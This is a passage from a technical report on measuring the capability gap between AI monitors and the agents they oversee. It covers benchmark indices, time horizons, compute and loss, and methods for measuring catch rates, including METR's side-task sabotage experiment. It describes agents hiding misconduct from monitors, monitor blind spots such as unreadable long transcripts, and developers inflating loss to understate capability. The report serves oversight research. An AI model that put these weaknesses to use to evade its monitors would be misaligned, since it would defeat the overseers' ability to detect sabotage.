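By this conversion, GPT-5 can handle tasks 26 times as long as GPT-4o can at a 50% success rate. The conversion has an R² of 0.85, meaning that capability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Individual benchmarks generally did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 across the 18 that had enough data. The conversion can still have sizeable errors for a single model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates GPT-5's horizon at around 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the conversion is about a third too high.

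### The Epoch Capabilities Index

New models and benchmarks soon make published ratings out of date, so Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which applies the same formula to 41 benchmarks. The index now sets its scale using two models instead of one benchmark, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues put these models 0.84 units apart, so 20 index points correspond to roughly a 22-fold difference in time horizon, and the horizon doubles about every 4.5 points. These conversions are only rough guides because the index and the paper's ratings come from separate fits.

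Epoch AI illustrates the role of the slope with WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A 10-point gap on the capability index, between a monitor at 140 and an agent at 150, would correspond to a gap of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

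The current index comes from a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI publishes the mean and a 90% interval. It includes a model only if at least four of its normalised benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, so a model gets no rating if nearly every test is too easy or too hard for it.

The gap between a monitor's rating and an agent's is also uncertain. If the monitor's interval is 3 points either way and the agent's is 4, and the errors are independent, the gap is uncertain by about 5 points either way. But the errors may not be independent, because both ratings depend on the same estimates of benchmark difficulty. Epoch AI publishes its code, so a tester can rerun the fit, subtract one rating from the other in each plausible solution, and take the interval from those differences. The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no intervals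 because Epoch AI defined the scale by setting GPT-5 exactly 20 points ahead, though their true relative ability is still uncertain.

A model's rating also depends on its settings. In an earlier edition of the index, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was rated 142.5 when it could reason at length before answering and 138.1 when it could not. A company that turns off its monitor's reasoning to save money should use the lower rating, or it will underestimate the gap by more than four points.

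A developer can fit its own version of the index and include models it has not released. METR used Anthropic's version, called AECI, to study the company's progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate. A monitor that stays the same would fall behind such agents nearly twice as fast as before.

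### Time horizons as a scale of ratios

A time horizon also compares a model's ability with the difficulty of tasks, but it uses the time that people need as the measure of difficulty. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. With *p* for the model's chance of success, *t* for the human time and *H* for the model's time horizon, the curve has the form

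logit(p) = β × (log₂ H − log₂ t),

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the model succeeds half the time. The equation has the same shape as the one for benchmark scores, with log₂ *t* in place of difficulty and log₂ *H* in place of capability.

On this scale, the capability gap is log₂(H_agent / H_monitor), the number of doublings between the two horizons. An agent with a 16-hour horizon is three doublings ahead of a monitor with a 2-hour horizon. The gap is the same between an 8-hour agent and a 1-hour monitor. In a degradation curve, each doubling lowers the logit of the catch rate by a fixed amount. If a monitor catches 90% of misconduct when the horizons are equal and loses 0.4 logits per doubling, it will catch 73% of misconduct by an agent with eight times its horizon. METR used this kind of ratio in its side-task experiment.

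*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest time horizon figures. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons double about every 3.6 months. If a company kept the same monitor for a year while its agents followed that trend, the ratio of the agents' horizon to the monitor's would grow about tenfold.

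Both horizons must come from the same set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR revised its tasks and testing software, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to those of the two GPT-4 versions therefore grew by factors of 2.4 and 3.6. This adds between one and two doublings to the capability gap, although the models had not changed.

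Equal ratios between time horizons may not represent equal differences in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no equivalent of the degree Celsius, a unit that always represents the same amount of change. A higher benchmark score is evidence that one model is better than another, but it doesn't show by how much. Item response theory gets its evenly spaced units by assuming that the probability of success is a sigmoid function of ability, and time horizons get theirs by assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take.

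Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the second assumption on METR's data for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. He fitted a flexible curve to the relation between human time and difficulty. The curve was close to straight over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

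That could bias a degradation curve. Suppose a tester measures catch rates for monitors with horizons near 3 minutes and agents with horizons near 30 minutes. The ratio is 10, but the difference in ability is small, so the monitors do fairly well. If the tester then applies the curve to a 30-minute monitor and a 5-hour agent, also a ratio of 10, the curve will overestimate the catch rate, assuming that catch rates depend on ability and not on human time as such. The tester can reduce this error by converting each horizon to a difficulty with Fithian's curve and subtracting the difficulties.

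### Why the top of the scale is hard to measure

The agent's horizon is usually less certain than the monitor's, because the agent is nearer the top of the scale, where there are few suitable tasks. METR calls measurements above 16 hours on its earlier task suite unreliable. That suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and the choice of tasks often made an estimate uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction. If both horizons had independent errors of that size, their ratio would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.7. But some of the error may cancel, because the monitor and the agent attempt the same tasks.

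A logistic curve can locate the 50% point only if the model fails often enough. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* contains an extreme example, for tasks that the model had to answer without first writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra had saturated ten of the shorter benchmarks, and the suite had too few long tasks to show how long a task had to be before the model usually failed. The first fit gave a horizon of 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that the model would fail all of them lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. The model's answers were the same in both fits, so the eightfold difference came entirely from the assumed failures.

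Longer tasks would help, but someone has to time people doing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would alone take 3,200 hours of specialists' work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the best models would take little more than seven months to reach the upper end of a suite whose longest tasks are four times the current horizon.

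METR's update also includes tasks that call for judgement and are hard to score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of them. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, and they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but the 27-hour figure applies only to tasks with checkable answers. Hiding misconduct from a monitor probably takes judgement as well as technical skill, since the agent has to guess what will look suspicious.

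Agents do worse on real work than their headline time horizons would suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This doesn't necessarily distort the measured capability gap, because if real work cuts the monitor's and the agent's horizons by the same factor, their ratio is unchanged. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the difference between benchmark horizons and real-work horizons has been growing. If so, newer agents lose more than older monitors do, and a ratio measured on benchmarks exaggerates how far the agent is ahead in real work.

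### One axis or several

All these measures describe a model's ability with a single number. Ho and colleagues tested whether one number is enough by comparing each model's actual scores with the scores that number predicts. The predictions were good on average, with a mean R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, but the errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code, and Google DeepMind more for tasks that combine text and images.

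Models with similar ratings on the index can still perform very differently on a single benchmark. In Epoch AI's table, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is rated 133.6 and GPT-4.1 mini 134.7. On the mock AIME, a mathematics test, they score 9% and 45%, a difference of 2.1 logits.

The choice of benchmarks determines which abilities the index reflects. Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's average score rather than results on individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its weight. A collection with many mathematics benchmarks will therefore produce an index that gives more weight to mathematics.

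Researchers have tried measuring capability on more than one axis. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of nearly the same data, in which two components explained most of the variation in scores. The first was close to general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that is common among Claude models. There are also versions of the index with four skill axes. However, most models have been tested on so few of the benchmarks that repeated fits can produce different axes unless the analyst adds assumptions, such as that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last.

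Specialisation matters most when the monitor and the agent come from different developers. Suppose a monitor has a rating of 140 on a general index and two agents have ratings of 150. The monitor and the first agent come from the same developer, and both rate 4 points lower on coding than on the general index. The second agent comes from another developer and rates 4 points higher on coding. On coding alone, the monitor is 10 points behind the first agent and 18 behind the second. If the agents hide their misconduct in code, the monitor will probably catch less of the second agent's, even though the general index puts both agents 10 points ahead of the monitor.

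With a random mixture of pairs, such differences would scatter the points around the curve. They can distort the results more when the developer varies with the size of the gap. For example, a company might test small gaps with its own slightly older models as monitors and large gaps with cheap models from other developers. The cheap monitors might then miss misconduct partly because they are weak at this particular kind of work, but the company would attribute all of those misses to the gap if it relied on the curve. It could check for this by testing some monitors from each developer at similar gaps.

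The relation between the axes can also change over time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that progress has accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models more easily. It finds no acceleration on a version of WeirdML without external tools, although the data are too limited to rule it out. A general index averages over these differences, so it could understate how quickly agents are pulling ahead of an old monitor at coding.

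### Tasks closer to the monitored work

If agents mostly write code, a coding scale is a natural choice for the horizontal axis. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, and Ho and colleagues note that users can apply their method to a selection of benchmarks or give some more weight.

Even within one field, success can vary widely from task to task. In OpenAI's breakdown of its internal research work, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. A company could therefore build a test from its own recent tasks, in the same proportions as its agents do them, and run every monitor and agent on it. With a pass or fail for each task, the company could estimate each task's difficulty separately and avoid the problem of arbitrary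 weights.

A narrow coding test with a few hundred tasks gives wider error margins than 41 benchmarks do, and agents may saturate it sooner. Outside models have no ratings on it until the company runs them. A benchmark can also look relevant and still measure the wrong thing. SWE-bench Verified consists of real coding tasks, but when Ho and colleagues used it alone to predict METR's largely software-based time horizons, its R² was negative, so its predictions were worse than guessing the average horizon for every model. The company can find out whether a coding scale is better for monitoring by testing whether it predicts catch rates better than the general index does.

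There is also a difference between doing a task and checking somebody else's work on it. A coding benchmark shows how well the agent can do its job, but the monitor's job is to read a transcript and notice what is wrong. A tester could score the agent on coding tasks and the monitor on finding known faults in code. The two scores would have different units, so subtracting one from the other would make no sense, but each can have its own coefficient in the curve:

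logit(catch rate) = *a* + *b*_M × monitor's score − *b*_A × agent's score.

The same equation is useful when both scores come from one index, because monitors and agents may get better at their roles at different rates, as they did in the oversight games of Engels and colleagues.

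## Measuring the gap with compute, and choosing among the measures

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Unlike a rating or a benchmark score, it is a physical quantity with a fixed unit. It doesn't change when new models join a leaderboard, and no model can saturate it. A developer knows the figure before testing the model and can estimate it before training begins. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token (a word or part of a word), training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A model with 70 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

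Within one family of models, which share a design and training data and differ mainly in scale, more compute usually means more ability. Each further improvement takes a multiple of the compute that came before, so the natural measure of the gap is a ratio, counted in factors of ten (orders of magnitude):

gap = log10(agent's compute / monitor's compute).

An agent with 100 times its monitor's compute is two orders of magnitude ahead.

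### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used this scale to study whether a weak model can supervise a much stronger one. Their models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) They trained a small model on the correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. A larger model, the student, then learned from those labels. To find the student's ceiling, they also trained the larger model on correct answers. The result is a fraction, the performance gap recovered:

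PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2. An extra training term that encouraged confident predictions raised the share recovered to nearly 80%. Students did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

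Compute was a reasonable scale here because all the models had the same general architecture and pretraining data. But the experiment doesn't give a degradation curve for monitors, because the students had no incentive to hide anything and the score measures what a student learned rather than a supervisor's catch rate.

Later researchers applied the same set-up to open models and measured the gap in parameters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) pairs four supervisors of one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion. One question in the paper is how a student that scores 60% can reach 75% by learning from a teacher that scores 70%. This makes sense if each model has knowledge the other lacks, so the study tests whether the similarity between the two predicts the student's gain. Two pairs with the same size ratio can differ greatly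 in how much their knowledge overlaps. For oversight itself, Engels and colleagues used Elo ratings and METR used time horizons.

Parameter count is also a poor guide to monitoring skill. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) tested 24 monitors on code with planted backdoors. The best monitor was a 27-billion-parameter model, while a 32-billion-parameter model was one of the weakest.

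### From raw to effective compute

Raw compute can rank even two models from the same company in the wrong order. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Ho and colleagues rate GPT-5 higher on their benchmark-based capability scale, at 2.65 compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 monitored GPT-5, the monitor would be ahead in raw pretraining compute but behind by 0.56 units on the capability scale, or roughly an eightfold difference in time horizon.

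The reason is that developers keep finding ways to get more ability from each operation. Effective compute corrects for this. It is the amount of compute that a developer using the methods of some reference date would have needed to reach the same capability. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year and the agent's methods are *t* years newer than the monitor's, then

effective ratio = (agent's compute / monitor's compute) × g^t.

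Ho and colleagues used their capability scale to estimate that *g* is about six. If a monitor was trained with 10^25 operations and an agent was trained a year later with 10^26, the raw ratio is 10 and the effective ratio is 60. If the agent really used only 3 × 10^25 operations, the effective ratio is 18.

Those two effective gaps are 1.78 and 1.26 orders of magnitude. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of misconduct at a gap of zero and loses one logit per order of magnitude. It would catch 60% at the larger gap and 72% at the smaller one. An error of that size in the agent's compute therefore moves the prediction by 12 percentage points, even if the degradation curve is right.

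Such errors are likely, because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. So *g*, the part of the effective ratio that nobody can measure directly, accounts for most of the gap between an old monitor and a new agent.

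Even the official disclosure of "under 10^26" operations leaves a wide range, since the agent might have used anything from, say, 10^25 to 10^26. The effective ratio between that agent and a year-old monitor that used 10^25 operations could be anywhere from 6 to 60. The company knows the true figure, so compute is a much better scale for its own planning than for outsiders checking its safety case.

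The efficiency factor is uncertain, and the error compounds over time. With a raw ratio of 10, efficiency that grows threefold a year gives an effective ratio of 30 after one year and 90 after two, while tenfold growth gives 100 and 1,000. The rate may also differ between companies. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes the company trains models more efficiently than its competitors do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a Chinese news report. If so, a Claude agent would be further ahead of another company's monitor than the industry-wide rate implies.

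A single efficiency factor may not suit even two models from one company. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his illustration, which uses invented numbers, mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each token) makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If a company adopted it for a small monitor and a large agent at those two scales, the ratio of their effective compute would grow 3.6-fold, while the standard calculation, which applies one factor to both, would show no change. Small monitors would then fall further behind than that calculation suggests, even if the company updated them as often as its agents.

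Measuring the gap with compute also requires deciding which compute to count. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. Some of that compute improves a model without appearing in the total for its own training run. For example, a small monitor that learns from a larger model's outputs gains ability from the larger model's compute.

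### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures the result of pretraining instead of the resources that went into it. A tester gives the model text that was not in its training data and records the probability *p* the model assigned to each actual next token. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is e raised to that loss, so the loss is also known as log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. A lower loss is better, so the capability gap is the monitor's loss minus the agent's.

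OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes loss as an industry-wide measure of progress. On OpenAI's internal codebase, GPT-3.5 has a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki argues that loss is likely to stay informative while benchmarks go out of date. Developers can also measure loss before the later stages of training, so they can estimate early how far a future agent will be ahead of the current monitor.

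Pachocki acknowledges that equal differences in loss don't represent equal differences in ability. No model can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor is 0.60, the step from 0.99 to 0.91 removes 21% of the avoidable loss (the part above the floor), while the smaller step from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38%. If the floor is 0.50, the figures are 16% and 23%. Extrapolating a straight line from past gaps in raw loss would therefore tend to understate how much harder the next agent is to monitor.

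A more serious problem is that loss doesn't capture the effects of post-training, the later stages in which models learn to reason at length, use tools and complete tasks. Kaplan compared loss with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article.

| Model | Pretraining loss (OpenAI's scale) | AECI |
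|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If GPT-4o monitored o3, the gap would be 22 points on the index but almost zero in loss. If GPT-4.5 were the monitor, which model is ahead would depend on the measure. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their index scores rise from 130 to 140.5.

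The relation between loss and ability also changes over time. From Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, Anthropic's loss fell by 0.002 and its index score rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.2 to an unreleased model in November, the loss fell by 0.012, six times as much, but the index score rose by only 6.9 points. 机器之心 reports that METR found OpenAI's loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026 as before, while the capabilities index had not accelerated comparably. If a company fitted a degradation curve in units of loss to models from before 2026, its predictions for later models could therefore be badly wrong.

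Models from different companies are also harder to compare. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.279 and GPT-4o's 0.904 come from different test texts, so their difference doesn't measure the gap between the models. The newsletter thezvi points out that models also use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. A tokenizer that makes longer tokens gives the model fewer but harder predictions, which raises the loss per token without making the model worse.

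One remedy is to report bits per byte, which spreads the total loss over the length of the text:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

Suppose two models read the same 1,000-byte passage. The first splits it into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.80 nats per token. The second splits it into 200 tokens and has a loss of 0.95 nats per token. The second model predicts the passage better despite its higher loss per token, because its total loss is 190 nats, against 200 for the first. In bits per byte, that is 0.274 against 0.289.

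The two models must still be tested on the same text, and nobody may train on it. This is possible when companies cooperate. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test set, with the same tokenizer, and obtained 0.819, which it placed in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The choice of text also matters. OpenAI's codebase is a sensible test for coding agents, but Pachocki notes that it is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of the data they were trained on.

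If companies agreed to limits based on loss, developers would also have a reason to let the loss understate a model's capability. Kaplan argues that they could do this at almost no commercial cost, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, because customers never see the loss. In monitoring, an agent whose loss was inflated this way would appear closer in capability to its monitor than it was.

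Despite these weaknesses, loss might predict something that a general index misses. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning. A monitor that relies on that reasoning would then have less to read. A company can test whether loss adds anything by including it in its model of the catch rate and checking whether the predictions improve.

### Compute spent when the model runs

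The compute a model uses when it runs can also change the gap, even if its weights stay the same. A model will often do better if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts. OpenAI notes that written reasoning drastically increases capabilities without reducing perplexity, so neither pretraining loss nor training compute reflects the difference.

Suppose a monitor scores 140 on a capability index and an agent scores 150 when both reason at length. Switching off reasoning lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by about four points. If it lowers these models' scores by four points too, the gap grows from 10 points to 14 when only the monitor's reasoning is off, and shrinks to 6 when only the agent's is off.

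The tester should rate each model at the settings it will have in use, and state its reasoning budget, its tools and the number of attempts it gets. Adding running compute to training compute would barely reflect a larger reasoning budget. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a 30-billion-parameter monitor that reads a 50,000-token transcript and writes a 500-token verdict uses about 3 × 10^15 operations. If it first thinks for 20,000 tokens, it uses about 4.2 × 10^15. Both figures are negligible beside the 10^25 operations of training, although the extra thinking may well change what the monitor catches.

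Published comparisons don't always use equivalent settings. Anthropic's November index scores are 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. But Anthropic tested Claude at its best internal settings and OpenAI's model at publicly available ones, so part of the three-point difference may come from the settings. An agent that works for days on a company's own systems may also have much more compute than it had on the benchmark, in which case the real gap is larger than the measured one.

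### Choosing among the measures

| Scale | What it needs | Where it fails | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | Public votes, or many contests between monitors and agents | Votes reflect taste; contest ratings don't exist for an untested agent | To predict new pairings of models that have already faced other opponents |
| Benchmark index | Scores for both models on several overlapping benchmarks | Saturated tests; specialised models | As the default, especially with models from several developers |
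| Time horizon | Tasks with human completion times, and one suite for both models | Too few long tasks; work that is hard to score | When agents do long software tasks within the suite's range |
| Effective compute | Both training totals and a rate of efficiency gains | Secret totals; efficiency that varies with company and scale | To plan before training, or to compare models within one family |
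| Pretraining loss | Both models before post-training, on the same unseen text | Gains from post-training; unknown floor | As an early warning inside one company |

A tester should report the gap on at least two of these scales and plot the catch rates against each. Because the units of capability are uneven, as Lewis argues, the shape of the degradation curve depends partly on the scale. A line that is straight on one scale may bend on another, and there may be too few tested models to reveal the bend.

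The disagreement between two scales gives a rough idea of how much the choice of scale matters. Suppose a monitor catches 90%, 80% and 64% of misconduct by three agents. The agents are ahead of the monitor by 0, 5 and 10 points on a benchmark index, and by 0, 1.5 and 3 doublings of time horizon. In logits, the catch rates lie on a straight line against either scale. The next agent is ahead by 15 index points and 5.5 doublings. Extending the index line predicts a catch rate of 44%, while extending the time-horizon line predicts 31%. The existing data can't show which is right, and a report that used only the index would omit this 13-percentage-point disagreement.

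The two scales should also have different weaknesses. A benchmark index and a time horizon are both useful, but they tend to rise together, and both require tasks hard enough for the newest agents. Kinniment and colleagues conclude that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. A company that can see its own training data could pair the index with pretraining loss, which can be measured without finding harder tasks. The index would show gains from post-training that the loss misses. An outside tester, who seldom has access to the loss, could pair the index with a test built from the kind of work the monitor will oversee.

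If the two measures disagree about an agent, the tester should find out why before using either curve. From GPT-4o to o3, for example, the index rose while the loss barely moved. When that happens, the new ability came from post-training, which may also have changed how the agent reasons and what appears in its transcripts. The company then has good reason to test its monitor directly on the new agent instead of relying on catch rates from older ones.

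## Collecting catch rates from pairs of models

After choosing a scale for the capability gap, a tester measures a catch rate for each pair of monitor and agent. One example is SHUSHCAST, a prototype side-task experiment that METR published in January 2026. METR gave the monitor the instructions for the agent's main task and the transcript of the run, but not the instructions for the side task. The monitor's suspicion score was its estimate of the probability that the agent had been doing something other than its assigned work.

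The side tasks stand in for sabotage. METR used nine, ranging from copying a line of text into a file to solving a puzzle that would take a person about two hours. The six main tasks would take a person from two minutes to several hours. They came from HCAST, the collection of software tasks that most of METR's time horizons are based on.

### Choosing the pairs

The tester should vary the monitors and the agents independently. Suppose a company tests three monitors, rated 130, 140 and 150 on a capability index, and pairs each one only with an agent 10 points above it. The gap is 10 in every pair, so the company can't see how the catch rate changes with the gap. If the catch rate rises from 70% for the weakest pair to 80% for the strongest, extra capability must have helped the monitors more than the agents, but the company can't tell how much it helped either.

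If every monitor reads every agent's work, the same six models give nine pairs, with gaps from −10 to 30. Holding either the agent or the monitor fixed shows the effect of improving the other. Three of the pairs still have a gap of 10, and if their catch rates differ widely, the gap alone is a poor predictor of catch rate. METR made a similar comparison by selecting pairs whose time horizons were within 10% of each other.

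All the monitors can read the same transcripts, so a full grid needs only one set of runs per agent. With ten agents, ten monitors and 200 runs per agent, that means 2,000 agent runs and 20,000 transcript readings. An eleventh monitor adds 2,000 readings and no agent runs. But an unusual batch of runs by one agent affects its catch rate with every monitor, so the errors in those catch rates aren't independent.

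METR's grid was also incomplete. At OpenAI's request, only OpenAI's models monitored the GPT-5 transcripts that included its reasoning. Agents with visible reasoning did only the main tasks that were already public, because the services that supplied the reasoning also retained data. A simple average over all the available runs could therefore mix the effect of seeing the reasoning with the effect of different tasks or monitors. The tester can avoid this by comparing results only on the tasks and monitors that both conditions share.

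### Innocent runs and the threshold

Next, each agent does only the main tasks, which gives the tester innocent runs for setting the threshold. These runs should cover the same main tasks as the misconduct runs, in the same proportions, or the monitor's scores may reflect differences between the tasks.

METR set a separate threshold for each pair of models, so that each monitor flagged 5% of the paired agent's innocent runs. This matters because one agent's ordinary work may look stranger than another's. If a tester reused a threshold from older agents on a new agent with more unusual habits, the false positive rate might rise to 10%. The catch rate would rise too, which could hide a decline in the monitor's ability to tell misconduct from honest work.

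The scores may not allow a false positive rate of exactly 5%. Suppose that 3 of 120 innocent runs score above 0.10 and another 12 score exactly 0.10. The rate is 2.5% if the monitor flags only scores above 0.10, and 12.5% if it also flags scores of 0.10. The tester can get 5% on average by flagging each run that scores 0.10 with a probability of one in four. Misconduct runs that score 0.10 should be flagged with the same probability.

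### Counting the misconduct

The agent then repeats the main tasks with a side task added. METR's main outcome was the "percent uncaught", the share of all these runs in which the agent completed the side task and the monitor didn't flag it. A catch rate leaves out runs in which the agent failed or refused to do the side task. If *s* is the share of runs in which the agent completes the side task and *c* is the catch rate among those runs, then

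percent uncaught = s × (1 − c).

Two invented agents show how different the measures can be:

| Agent | Completes the side task | Catch rate | Percent uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 19% |
| B | 50% | 60% | 20% |

A and B are about equally hard to monitor as measured by percent uncaught, but the monitor misses twice as large a share of B's successful misconduct. Percent uncaught estimates how often an agent would get away with a side task if told to try, while the catch rate estimates how reliably the monitor catches successful misconduct. A degradation curve needs the catch rate because a future agent that wanted to misbehave would have no reason to refuse and might rarely fail.

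Refusals and failures can therefore change the percent uncaught without any change in the monitor or in the agent's ability to avoid it. GPT-5 failed the side task in 9% of its runs. The model o3-pro refused most often, and it almost always refused several of the side tasks, including one to install software with a known security flaw. If a developer trained its next agent to refuse more, the percent uncaught would fall and the monitor would appear to have improved.

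Counting only completed side tasks removes this problem but creates another, because each agent's catch rate then covers a different mix of tasks. METR found that GPT-5, as a monitor, caught almost every successful run on two of the longer and clearer side tasks. o3-pro almost always refused one of these tasks. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of runs with a conspicuous side task and 50% of runs with a subtle one. An agent that completes both equally often has a catch rate of 72.5%, while an agent that refuses the conspicuous one has a catch rate of 50%, even if it is no better at going unnoticed. The tester can correct for this by calculating a catch rate for each side task and averaging them with the same weights for every agent, using only the side tasks that all the agents completed often enough.

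Long transcripts can also distort the results. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not process 23% of its runs because the transcripts were longer than its context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. DeepSeek R1 had the same problem with 8.7% of runs, and the other monitors with less than 4%. METR gave each of these runs a suspicion score of zero, so the monitor could never catch the misconduct in them. A monitor that could not read 23% of transcripts, and caught 60% of the misconduct in the rest, would have a measured catch rate of 46%. Older and weaker models tend to have shorter context lengths, so the error is largest where the capability gap is largest, which makes the curve look too steep.

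Leaving out the unreadable transcripts only partly solves the problem. METR repeated its analysis with only the runs that every monitor could process, but those runs were shorter, and METR suspects that they were also easier to monitor. It plans to split long transcripts into chunks instead. The tester would then have to set the thresholds again. If a monitor had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each chunk, independently of the others, it would wrongly flag about 40% of innocent transcripts that were split into ten chunks.

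Some of METR's side tasks leave so little evidence in the transcript that METR doubts even a very capable monitor could be expected to notice them. If a fifth of the successful side tasks were like this, the catch rate would level off near 80% however strong the monitor was. METR wants to test actions, whose effects a monitor should in principle be able to see, separately from what an agent can work out silently.

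### Putting an interval on the catch rate

If the threshold is known exactly, the uncertainty in a catch rate depends only on the number of misconduct runs. The Wilson interval works well for this because it never goes below 0% or above 100%. For an observed catch rate ĉ in *n* runs, its 95% limits are

(ĉ + z²/2n ± z √(ĉ(1 − ĉ)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

A monitor that catches 45 of 50 runs has an interval from 79% to 96%, and one that catches 14 of 14 has an interval from 78% to 100%.

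The threshold adds a second, often larger, source of error. With METR's 120 innocent runs, the true false positive rate could be from about 2% to 11%. Suppose the monitor's scores on innocent runs and on misconduct runs follow two bell curves of equal width, and the monitor catches 60% of misconduct at a true false positive rate of 5%. It would then catch 44% at a false positive rate of 2% and 75% at 11%.

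An approximate formula combines the two errors. Let *n* be the number of successful misconduct runs, *m* the number of innocent runs, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false positive rate. Let *R* be the number of points by which the catch rate rises for each extra point of false positives. Then

variance of the catch rate ≈ c(1 − c)/n + R² × f(1 − f)/m.

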